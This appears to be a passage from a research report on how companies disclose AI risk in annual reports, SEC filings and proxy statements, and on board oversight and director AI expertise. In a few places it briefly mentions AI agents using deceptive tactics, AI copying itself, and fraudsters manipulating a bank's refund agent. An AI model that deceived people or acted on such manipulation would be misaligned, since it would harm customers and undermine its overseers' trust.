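The best measurement of how much detail companies give comes from Britain. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) analysed 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 UK listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026. UK law requires companies to describe their principal risks in these reports, and under official guidance those risks should be specific to the company. Jaworski and Sutton searched each report in full, so they could also find controls that a company described outside its list of risks.

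A keyword filter first selected passages containing terms such as "artificial intelligence", "neural network" or "ChatGPT", along with the two paragraphs on either side. Vaguer terms such as "data analytics" didn't count on their own. This produced 24,189 passages.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, then classified the passages in two stages. It first labelled each passage by subject, such as the company's use of AI, a risk from AI, a supplier, or harm that AI had already caused. Vague mentions of AI got a separate label, and the model rejected false matches such as "ML" for megalitres in a water company's report. In the second stage, it sorted the risk passages into ten categories and rated how substantive each was. The last column of this table shows the ratings applied to the invented bank.

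| Rating | What the passage contains | Example from Jaworski and Sutton | What the bank might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Nothing specific to the company | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | "AI could affect our operations." |
| Moderate | An area of risk, but no mechanism or control | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" | "AI agents could make errors in customer service." |
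| Substantive | A specific mechanism, with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets | A company has set aside £5 million to make three high-risk AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a set date | "Fraudsters could learn which wording gets a refund from our agent, so we cap refunds at $50." |

To check the model, one person labelled 474 passages from 30 reports. The model found 97% of the passages that described an AI risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risks did describe one. The basic count is therefore reasonably accurate, though it may be a little high. The model was much worse at sorting risks into categories, where its agreement with the human labels averaged 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same person reviewed every disagreement after seeing the model's answer, which could have made the model look better than it was. All the passages came from large companies'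 reports, so the check is weak evidence of how well the model handles small companies' reports.

In 2025, 643 of 1,561 annual reports (41.2%) mentioned AI as a risk. The researchers classed 67 of those reports as substantive, which is about 10% of the 643 and 4.3% of all reports that year. They classed another 11% of the 643 as pure boilerplate. The other 78.5%, roughly 505 reports, were moderate, meaning the company named an area of risk but didn't explain how the harm would happen or what it was doing about it.

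The 4.3% figure covers 67 reports, but more may contain something substantive about AI risk. Each report received the most common rating among its risk passages, with ties going to the higher rating, so a report with one detailed passage about a refund agent and three vague ones about regulation would count as moderate. Jaworski and Sutton also warn that the line between moderate and substantive is subjective, and that the model may draw it differently from a human expert.

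| Year | Reports mentioning AI risk | Reports with substantive AI risk disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

The gap between the two columns has widened every year, but the warnings haven't become much vaguer since 2023. Throughout that time, roughly one in ten reports that mentioned AI risk was substantive. The number of substantive reports rose from about three in 2020 to 67 in 2025.

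Large companies warn about AI far more often than small ones. In 2025, 68.6% of reports from the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% of reports from AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies. Judging by their reports, AIM companies use less AI, but they also follow lighter governance rules and have fewer people to write about risk. Some of the difference therefore probably reflects rules and staffing more than directors' beliefs.

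### Why the detail is missing

Jaworski and Sutton offer four explanations, which could all be partly true. Cautious, general language may simply be the norm in annual reports. Boards may lack the processes or information to say anything specific. Companies may mention AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. Or they may stay vague on purpose, because details could lead to lawsuits or alarm investors.

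The format of annual reports can't fully explain why so few AI risk disclosures are substantive, since companies can evidently be specific in these reports when they want to. In the same 2025 reports, 33.8% of those that described the company's own use of AI did so substantively, more than three times the share for AI risk.

Immature oversight could explain the vague disclosures, since few directors in PwC's survey said they receive good information linking AI outcomes, risks and performance. If so, the detail would probably improve as boards gain experience, but the share of substantive reports has barely changed since 2023. However, hundreds of companies have started mentioning AI risk in that time, and if their reports are vague, they could mask improvement among the others. Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which makes boards report on whether important controls worked,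 may help distinguish between these explanations over the next few years.

Companies report almost no harm that AI has already caused, which is consistent with deliberate vagueness. The model found passages about such harm in only seven of the 9,821 reports, and when the researchers read them, only four described a real incident. AI has surely harmed more than four of these companies or their customers in six years. But many incidents are too small for an annual report, and others may appear only in court filings or news stories, so the low count doesn't show that companies are concealing anything.

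### What happens to the warnings after an incident

Two studies from autumn 2026 compare American companies' warnings with AI incidents recorded in public databases. In the larger study, Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the risk factors that the companies involved published before and after. They used language models to sort the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had disclosed the type that its incident fell under.

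For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after. This share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a disclosure needs only to cover the same type of risk as the incident to count as a match, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies warned about 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or concentration of power.

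Companies that only used an AI system had warned about the type of risk beforehand in 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied one. That matters for ordinary businesses such as the bank, whose lawyers may rely on a general warning about faulty products. The study excludes developers that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

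Companies rarely make a noticeable change to their risk factors after an incident, even though it should give the board a reason to reconsider its view of AI risk. In 845 cases, the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. It left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of these cases, and in another 44% it changed the wording without adding anything about that type of risk. It revised the passage to name the technology, product or harm involved in only 2.7% of cases, and reported the incident itself in a further 1.2%. A board could have discussed any of these incidents at length and still approved the old text, especially at a company so large that one incident wouldn't matter to investors.

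*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) searched SEC filings from the 12 months after each of 307 incidents. It found a specific account of the incident in four cases and a related legal consequence in three more. For 278 incidents, the company had published only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and only 84 of those passages matched both the technology and the harm. The specific disclosures mostly involved large sums or formal legal action. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its self-driving car business.

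The researchers found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose severe incidents, but with only seven disclosed cases, they could easily have missed such a pattern. Their sample also depends on press coverage, and a few technology companies dominate it, with Alphabet and Meta accounting for more than half.

Neither study tested whether warning about a risk makes a company safer. Disclosure can improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But those records covered what had already happened, whereas a risk factor about AI usually describes something that might happen. A company can repeat it every year without revealing whether its safeguards are improving.

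### What a rising count says about boards

The rise in warnings shows that managers and lawyers at most large American companies now consider AI worth mentioning to investors and that their boards have let them mention it, but not how many boards discussed the subject.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies began disclosing many types of AI risk together after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, instead of gradually following those that had disclosed them first. This suggests that they were reacting to the same event. But the sudden rise could have come from directors becoming worried or from lawyers reading the same client memo.

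Allmendinger and colleagues review earlier research which found that companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, so a disclosure was some evidence of a company's exposure. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose these risks regardless of their exposure, and the link weakened. Companies in the S&P 500 may already be disclosing AI risks in the same way. Because 83% of them include an AI warning, readers can infer little about a particular board from the fact that its company has one.

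Changes to a company's text could be more informative, but they too have become routine. *S&P 500's Automation Anxieties* (Greaves, 2025) compared companies' risk factors in 2024 and 2025 to find new or altered passages about AI. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* reports that 76% of S&P 500 companies expanded their AI risk disclosures.

Unusual detail is better evidence of a board's concern. If the bank wrote that fraudsters had exploited its refund agent, named the amount lost and described the new cap, somebody there must have investigated the incident and told the people who draft the 10-K. Even that might reflect a diligent risk department more than a worried board. To test whether detail is linked to better safeguards, researchers could start by comparing the companies behind the 67 substantive UK reports with similar ones that gave only vague warnings, to see which had stronger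 controls and fewer incidents afterwards.

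## Which severe AI risks large companies leave out

Counting AI warnings shows how many companies mention AI risk, but not whether they mention the risks that could do the most harm. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) at the MIT FutureTech research group searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for 24 specific AI risks. They then compared the results with 272 experts' ratings of the same risks.

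The researchers took the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and picked another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. In their estimates for the largest 1,000, each randomly picked company stands for nine. Of the 200 companies, 89 are based in the United States and 26 in China.

Early in 2026, the team collected each company's latest annual report, searched its website and used AI agents to look for documents elsewhere. They kept 539 documents, including sustainability reports, AI principles and corporate policies. In June, they invited companies to correct the record. Their emails reached 173 companies, and 16 replied.

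A keyword search of the documents produced 7,085 passages, and GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, labelled those that acknowledged any of the 24 risks. A company acknowledged a risk if it recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it didn't describe a response. The company had to tie the risk to AI, so a general mention of "privacy concerns" didn't count. A person reviewed every classification and made the final decision for each company and risk. The categories still leave room for judgement, since in a test on 500 passages the human coders generally agreed with the model better than with one another.

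### The risks companies name

Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). The table shows the five risks the largest 100 companies acknowledged most often and five others that matter for the comparison with experts.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) | Experts' estimate of the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
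|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks that use AI | 35% | 16.1% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams that use AI | 29% | 11.0% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% | 37% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | 52% |
| Dangerous capabilities (AI that could cause mass harm, for example by deceiving people or copying itself) | 4% | 0.4% | 54% |
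| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe AI) | 0% | 0.9% | 53% |
| Power centralisation (AI concentrating power in a few hands) | 0% | 0.0% | 50% |

The 0.9% for competitive dynamics comes from one company, the information and software business Wolters Kluwer. It wrote that some AI vendors "may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive.

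Only Alphabet and IBM acknowledged misalignment. Alphabet did so minimally, noting in its May 2024 safety framework that protection against misaligned AI "may require additional Framework components". IBM went further and listed ways AI agents can act against human values, including by using deceptive tactics.

Both companies are AI developers, meaning they build general-purpose models. Of the 13 AI developers among the largest 100 companies, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination as a risk and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. With so few developers, one more acknowledging misalignment would have raised that figure by eight percentage points, but one or two coding mistakes couldn't account for the whole gap.

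### How the experts rated the same risks

The ratings come from an earlier survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

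For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Severe harm, the level below, started at a loss of $100 million. Experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

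These numbers are probably too high. People who are worried about AI are more likely to join a survey about its risks, and some of these experts nominated themselves. The researchers also warn that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but some tournaments used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

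The order of the risks may be slightly more reliable than the probabilities, but the five risks that experts rated most severe all averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Comparing companies with experts

Saeri and colleagues first checked whether companies were more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts considered most severe. The Spearman correlation was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28), on a scale where 1 means two rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other.

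The paper calls severity and acknowledgement "uncorrelated", but with only 23 risks to rank, the interval is too wide to tell whether companies have a moderate tendency to neglect the most severe risks, a slight tendency to mention them more often, or no tendency either way. The researchers left out the welfare of AI systems because experts had interpreted those questions in different ways. The result rules out a close match between what companies disclose and what experts fear, but it doesn't show that companies avoid severe risks in general. They mentioned weapons and cyberattacks more than almost anything else.

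Experts also rated how vulnerable each industry is to each risk, on a five-point scale. Companies followed these ratings to some extent. Among the largest 100, the chance that a company acknowledged a risk rose by 7.4 percentage points with each extra point of vulnerability (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 10.8). But companies in industries that experts rated extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

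Technology and media companies may account for much of this relationship. Experts considered these companies extremely vulnerable to almost every risk, and the companies acknowledged 7.1 risks on average, perhaps because they write more about AI in general. Experts also considered financial companies extremely vulnerable to most of the risks, but those companies acknowledged only 2.9 on average, the same as the average for the 100 largest companies.

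Of the 21 financial companies in the largest 100, 11 acknowledged that criminals could use AI for fraud, and 10 acknowledged that AI could discriminate. Only four acknowledged that AI systems can be unreliable, and only two acknowledged that attackers can exploit weaknesses in them. The invented bank's refund agent could fail in either of those last two ways.

Saeri and colleagues found no sign that companies were more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts thought they should address. They did not report a correlation for this comparison, and one would be hard to detect among AI developers, because experts rated the developers' responsibility between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5 for every risk.

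AI developers acknowledged more risks than other companies, 8.1 on average. Four of the largest 100 companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and all four were developers. But developers mentioned discrimination more than five times as often as misalignment, even though experts thought severe harm was about equally likely from both and rated developers slightly more responsible for misalignment (4.9) than for discrimination (4.6).

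### Why other studies report higher rates

The finding that most large companies acknowledge no AI risk seems to contradict the studies of annual reports, especially The Conference Board's.

| Source | Companies | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | AI disclosed as a material risk | 72% by August 2025, 83% by December |
| Saeri and colleagues | Largest 100 worldwide | Any of 24 AI risks, in any public document | 68% |
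| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | More than 7,000 that file 10-Ks | Any mention of AI in the risk factors for 2024 | 43% |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK listed companies | AI described as a risk in a 2025 annual report | 41% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Largest 1,000 worldwide | Any of 24 AI risks, in any public document | 38% |

The results differ partly because the researchers studied different companies. American rules require every company in the S&P 500 to publish risk factors, while more than half of the 200 companies in the MIT sample have their headquarters outside the United States. The MIT sample also includes businesses with little obvious connection to AI, such as the Chinese liquor maker Kweichow Moutai.

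How a study defines AI risk matters at least as much. The MIT study's 24 risks have no category for the cost of complying with AI regulation, losing customers to a competitor with better AI, or wasting money on an AI project. Yet Jaworski and Sutton found that strategic and competitive risks were the most common type in UK annual reports for 2025, appearing in 27% of all reports. A company that warned only about competitors would count as disclosing AI risk in their study but as acknowledging none of the 24 risks in the MIT study. Some of the companies in the 32% and 62% therefore probably do warn investors about AI.

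Whether a company appears to leave out a risk can also depend on which of its reports are read. *Companies are using AI more than ever* (Partnership on AI, 2025) describes the nonprofit's review of formal reports from 50 of the world's largest companies. In their financial reports, 82% of the companies disclosed the risk of breaking technology-related laws, compared with 8% in sustainability reports and none in reports about AI. Commitments to responsible AI, however, appeared in 52% of AI reports and only 30% of financial reports.

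But the MIT team read more types of document than The Conference Board did, which should have raised the team's figures. Its lower rates must come from differences in the companies sampled and the risks counted.

### Why companies might leave severe risks out

Companies may mostly report AI risks that could harm them, because Item 105 and similar rules for annual reports focus on what could hurt the company or its investors. If a company gained enormous power through AI, its shareholders would probably benefit, so the company would have little reason to warn them about it.

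Some passages that Saeri and colleagues quote fit this explanation, even where a company seems to acknowledge a severe risk. The category for weapons and cyberattacks covers everything from malware to biological weapons. In that category, PepsiCo warns that AI could help attackers create malware and so increase PepsiCo's own cybersecurity risks. Disney's entry under the devaluation of human creativity is about whether copyright law will protect its content. By contrast, Alphabet and Microsoft warn that their own models could help people carry out cyberattacks.

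The researchers chose these passages as examples and didn't measure how many acknowledgements were about harm to the public. Allmendinger and colleagues provide better evidence. In their study of AI incidents, companies had almost never warned about harms to society at large. Discrimination looks like an exception because it mainly hurts customers and job applicants, but it is also illegal in many countries, so it can cost a company money in court.

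Disclosure rules can't be the whole explanation, because the MIT team also read documents in which companies are free to discuss the public, and some do. In its code of ethics, L'Oréal discusses a skin-analysis tool that works less well on certain skin tones, and tells employees not to put a tool on the market if it doesn't serve all consumers. This is a form of deployment restraint that would be easy to miss in a search limited to risk factors. But no company acknowledged power centralisation in any of the 539 documents.

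Executives may also think the experts are wrong. Some doubt would be reasonable, since the experts are a partly self-selected group that sees at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks within five years. But companies could acknowledge a risk in this study without agreeing that it was likely or severe. The director surveys also show little sign that boards have considered misalignment and rejected it.

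Companies may also leave these risks out because they see them as a job for AI developers and governments. Experts largely agree, since they gave those two groups the most responsibility. A mining company can't stop a race between AI developers, so readers can infer little from its silence on the subject. But this doesn't excuse the 13 developers, none of which acknowledged competitive dynamics. It also doesn't cover every risk for companies that only use AI. Experts rated deployers' responsibility for risks from interactions between AI agents at 4.7 out of 5, yet only one of the 96 deployers among the largest 100 companies acknowledged those risks.

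Finally, companies may know about a risk and choose not to disclose it. A bank might not want to tell fraudsters that they can manipulate its refund agent. Saeri and colleagues respond that a company can call AI security a relevant risk without describing its defences, but they add that companies get little credit for disclosing AI risks and may attract criticism. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk and 68 acknowledged a risk, which is weak evidence that some prefer to talk about solutions. The companies rarely linked a measure to the risk it was meant to reduce.

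Self-interest seems to best explain the overall pattern, because it accounts for both the risks companies mention and the ones they omit. But the study can't distinguish a board that has discussed a risk privately from one that has never thought about it.

### Missing companies and documents

The sample covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The figures for AI developers therefore describe large technology companies that also build general-purpose models, and don't show how open specialist developers are about misalignment.

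The researchers also excluded model cards, which each describe a single AI model. A developer that tests its models for misalignment might well report the results there, so the 15% could understate what developers have said in public. They may have missed other documents too, particularly for companies that publish little in English.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both studies, and some companies in the sample help fund MIT FutureTech. The researchers say none of these funders influenced the findings, which are in any case unflattering to large companies.

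The results describe the public record in early 2026, which may have changed since. In November 2026, The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* counted 29 companies that had used "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in SEC filings since 2023. That is still a tiny share of the thousands of companies that file, and a company can use the term to promote its products as easily as to warn about them.

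## What proxy statements show about oversight and expertise

The invented bank's proxy statement would name the committee that oversees AI and summarise its duties, which a separate charter sets out in full. It would also describe each director's background, perhaps with a grid, called a skills matrix, showing who has experience in areas such as finance or AI. If a shareholder had asked for a public report on the refund agent, the bank would normally have to include the request in the statement, and the board could add a reply.

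A company's lawyers and managers draft most of its proxy statement. They have a reason to make the directors look well prepared, because shareholders use the statement to decide whether to re-elect them.

### Board oversight of AI

In an early count for ISS-Corporate, which advises companies on governance, Nikitas found that about 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed some board oversight of AI in proxy statements filed between September 2022 and September 2023 (*AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*).

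The 15% includes companies whose board or a committee oversaw or discussed AI, companies with at least one director who had AI expertise, and companies with an AI ethics board, which could be a group of employees. Most qualified only because of a director's expertise. Directors with AI expertise sat on 13% of boards, while just 1.6% of companies explicitly disclosed that the board or a committee oversaw AI.

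Later counts of oversight should be compared with the 1.6%. ISS-Corporate (2026) found that 22% of S&P 500 companies disclosed board oversight of AI in 2025. JD Supra's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 3.2% in 2023 to more than 20% in 2025. Explicit disclosure grew at least sixfold, but comparing the 22% with the original 15% would suggest that little had changed.

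Other counts cover different groups of companies. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) reviews the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, a group of very large companies within the S&P 500, for Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. Niemann's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) reports the accounting firm EY's review of the Fortune 100, the American companies with the highest revenue. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers 3,048 American companies, most of them much smaller. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, by Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026), gives Glass Lewis's figures for the 2026 season.

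| Source | Companies | Data from | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikitas | S&P 500 | 2022–23 | Oversight by the board or a committee | 1.6% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | 2025 | Board oversight | 22% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | January 2026 | Board oversight | 8% |
| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 | Oversight by the board or a committee | 54% |
| Niemann | Fortune 100 | 2025 | AI named as part of the board's oversight of risk | 48% |
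| Niemann | Fortune 100 | 2025 | A committee responsible for AI | 40% |
| Castro and colleagues | Large European companies | 2026 | Board oversight | About 70% |

Larger companies disclose more, which explains much of the spread. Differing definitions probably contribute too. If Glass Lewis and ISS-Corporate are both right, about 54 of the S&P 100 disclosed oversight in 2025, but only about 56 (14%) of the other 400 companies in the S&P 500 did. It's more likely that Glass Lewis accepted vaguer wording than that disclosure drops so steeply.

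For 2026, Castro and colleagues report how many American companies had an AI policy, not how many had board oversight of AI. About 21% of the Russell 1000, an index of roughly the thousand largest US companies, had a policy, up from around 15% in 2025. In continental Europe, the share of large companies with one rose from around one in five to more than half in a single year. A company can publish a policy much faster than it can change how its systems work, so the European increase probably overstates how much practice changed.

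Board oversight and AI policies seem to overlap less than one might expect. In Wenger's sample, 54% of companies disclosed oversight, 45% had a policy and 28% had both. If the two were unrelated, about 24% would have both.

### What the committees do

Of the S&P 100 companies that disclosed oversight, 63% assigned it to a specific committee and 37% to the full board. The audit committee is the most common choice. In EY's review, 21% of companies named it (Morrison, *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*, 2025). Technology committees have become more common since 2023, according to Morrison's summary of The Conference Board's research (*AI Governance*, 2026).

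A charter is better evidence of responsibility than a passing mention in a proxy statement, because it gives the committee a standing duty. Niemann found that when a committee other than audit oversaw AI, companies were more likely to write AI into its charter and tended to describe its work in more detail. At some companies, then, "the audit committee oversees AI" may mean little more than that AI was added to a long list of duties. Even a charter doesn't show how much time the committee spends on AI or what it has told managers to change.

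Wenger compared three companies' 2025 proxy statements, which show how differently boards can assign oversight of AI. Meta assigned AI, content and the wellbeing of young users to its privacy and product compliance committee. Citigroup's technology committee reviews managers' reports on the bank's policies, practices and standards for generative AI. At Lockheed Martin, the full board keeps primary responsibility, but the audit committee looks at AI in finance, another committee considers AI in classified programmes, and the governance committee oversees a sustainability plan that includes ethics training for AI developers.

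Wenger rates Lockheed's disclosure as exceptional and suggests that some readers may find Meta's insufficient. This is a fair comparison of how much the companies disclosed, but the passages Wenger quotes describe subjects and responsibilities, not decisions. A shareholder could read all three without learning whether any committee had delayed an AI system or asked for a further test.

### Counting AI experts

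The Conference Board reported that the share of S&P 500 directors with AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. This seems to contradict ISS-Corporate's finding of AI experts at 13% of companies by 2023.

ISS-Corporate counted companies with at least one expert, while The Conference Board counted directors. The Conference Board's press release is unclear about this because one heading describes the corresponding figure for technology skills, 51%, as a share of companies. But The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025) gives the same starting figure for technology (20% in 2021) and the same latest figure for cybersecurity (27%) as the press release, and presents both as shares of independent directors.

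The typical S&P 500 board has 10 to 12 members. If 65 of the 500 companies each had one AI expert on a board of 11, those companies would make up 13% of the index, but their experts would fill only 1.2% of its 5,500 seats. The Conference Board's figures of 1.5% and 2.7% are a little higher, which could easily be because some boards have two experts or because the Conference Board counted only independent directors.

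Three more recent studies give both kinds of figure. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports EY's count of directors whose companies cite their AI experience. *Enhancing AI Governance*, by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood for the investment data firm MSCI, covers 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) uses ISS's classification of directors' skills.

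| Source | Companies | Companies with at least one AI expert | Share of directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikitas | S&P 500, 2022–23 | 13% | – |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, 2025 | – | 2.7% |
| Tufford and colleagues | Developed countries, mid-2025 | 25% | 2% |
| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500, 2026 | 37% | 5% |
| Morgan Stanley | S&P 500, June 2026 | 68% | About 20% |

The definition makes a big difference even when the unit is the same. The last two rows cover the same index in the same year, but the share of directors Morgan Stanley reports is about four times the share EY reports.

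ISS-Corporate counted directors as having AI expertise if they had past or present work at a company in AI or a "relevant industry", a seat on such a company's board, or a certification in AI. Tufford and colleagues used a stricter test. They had three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 read each director's biography and vote on whether it showed substantial professional or academic expertise in AI. Board experience and bachelor's degrees didn't count. The votes matched human analysts' judgments on 97% of a sample of 254 biographies. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because only 2% of directors were experts and a model that labeled no one an expert would have been right about 98% of the time.

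EY's earlier count found that 44% of Fortune 100 companies mention AI expertise among their directors' qualifications, but this widely quoted figure doesn't show how many boards have that expertise. Morrison (2025) explains that it combines companies where at least one director has AI expertise (35%) with those that say they want it on the board (15%), and some companies are in both groups.

IBM director Martha Pollack is a computer scientist who edited a leading AI research journal. But the skills matrix that Tufford and colleagues describe has a category for "Innovation and Emerging Technologies", so a researcher who relied on that heading to count AI experts could record her only as a technology expert.

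### New experts or new biographies?

The share of S&P 500 companies citing a director's AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, according to Henderson and Smith. Much of that increase could have come from companies updating the biographies of existing directors. Niemann found that most of the Fortune 100 companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies in 2025 did so for people already on the board. In Morgan Stanley's data, 62% of directors with AI skills had joined their boards by 2022, compared with 63% of directors generally, which suggests that boards have not recruited heavily for AI skills since the release of ChatGPT.

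Some of the rewritten biographies may be accurate, since a director who ran a machine learning team in 2015 had no reason to mention it until investors started asking about AI. Others may be based on only a short course. In EY's review, the experience companies cited ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. The Conference Board warns that skills matrices are self-reported and often reflect a company's priorities as much as verified ability.

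Recruitment seems to account for part of the rise. Tufford and colleagues judged each director once, using the latest biography, and applied that judgement to the whole period. A company therefore couldn't gain an expert by rewriting a biography, yet the share of companies with an expert still grew from 15% to 25% between December 2021 and June 2025. The method may overstate this growth, because directors who left early have older biographies, which are less likely to mention AI.

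Companies may also start writing with automated counts in mind. Henderson and Smith report that investors increasingly use AI tools to compare filings, and they advise companies to write for these tools as well as for people. That could make useful information easier to find, or it could just lead companies to mention AI in more biographies without adding useful information.

Tufford and colleagues also asked whether boards had put their experts in a position to use what they know. An expert counted as "integrated" only if they met four further conditions:

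- They were independent of management and of any controlling owner.
- They owned at least $150,000 of the company's shares, or the company had a share ownership policy for directors.
- They sat on fewer than four boards.
- They led the board or sat on a committee responsible for audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk.

By mid-2025, 14% of companies had an integrated AI expert. The paper concludes that most boards with AI expertise have not integrated it, but 14% is more than half of the 25% of companies that had such expertise. Experts most often failed the last condition. A computer scientist who sat only on a technology committee would fail it unless that committee also handled one of the five listed subjects, even though the committee might be the best place to influence how the company uses AI. The measure helps identify experts with no formal role, but it can't show whether anyone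 listens to the experts who have one.

### How executives rate their boards

Executives see more of the board than shareholders do and can answer surveys anonymously. The Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice* describes a survey of 130 executives in corporate governance, sustainability and citizenship about their boards' understanding of AI. Only 23% considered their board highly fluent, 51% considered it moderately fluent, and 25% said it had low fluency or none. People in these jobs often help prepare the proxy statement, but they may not know enough about AI to judge directors' knowledge of it.

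These ratings don't necessarily contradict the proxy statements. A board with one AI researcher and ten directors who have never used a chatbot would count as having an expert, but the board as a whole would not be fluent in AI. Still, the published documents give a more flattering picture than Corporate Board Member's anonymous survey, in which few directors said their boards had strong AI expertise.

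Morrison (2026) reports from the same Conference Board survey that boards mostly learn about AI in ordinary meetings (67%) or from briefings by managers and experts (49%). Just 21% of the executives said their companies planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. Boards therefore probably learn much of what they know about AI from the managers whose AI projects they are supposed to question.

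The larger survey, by PwC and The Conference Board, asked 523 executives about their boards in general. Overall, 41% rated their board good or excellent, up from 35% a year earlier. But 35% said their board was slow to react to emerging risks and opportunities, and 34% said it wasn't keeping pace with digital transformation, including half of the 68 executives in financial services.

An executive who gives that answer may want the board to approve AI projects faster rather than supervise them more closely. The bank's head of customer service, for example, waiting for permission to launch the refund agent, could sincerely complain that the board is behind the times. The survey is better evidence that executives are dissatisfied with their boards than that they want more safeguards.

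Executives may contribute to weak oversight by not telling boards enough about risks. In *C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness*, Morrison (2026) reports that only 10% of executives thought a lack of the right information hindered the board's decisions, but 32% said management could be more open about key risks or internal challenges. Even if a proxy statement describes the risk committee well, directors can't oversee a fault in an AI refund agent, for example, if managers keep it from them.

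Executives and directors also differ on who should join the board. Among executives, 26% named AI expertise as one of the three kinds they most wanted to add. In PwC's 2026 survey of directors, 81% said fit with the board's culture was very important in a new member, while only 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI. But PwC also found that, among directors who wanted to replace a colleague, the share who gave insufficient expertise as a reason rose from 21% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

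### What shareholders ask, and how boards answer

A shareholder proposal is a request, usually non-binding, that all shareholders vote on. The shareholder who submits it gets up to 500 words to argue for it, and the board can explain at any length why it recommends voting against it.

These replies are among the few public texts in which a board argues for a view about AI. A company can name a danger in a risk factor without saying more about it, but in a reply the board has to address a particular request and give reasons for refusing it. The reply also appears as the board's own recommendation, whoever drafted it.

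A board's reply to a shareholder proposal is still advocacy, because the board wants to win the vote. If a shareholder asked the invented bank for a yearly report on wrongly rejected refunds, the board might answer that the risk committee already reviews error rates each quarter and that publishing them would help fraudsters. The first claim is useful because it describes a specific safeguard that someone with access to the bank's records could check. The second may be true, or it may be a way to avoid embarrassment. Directors who were very worried about the agent could sign the same reply as directors who had barely thought about it, since both might prefer to handle the problem privately.

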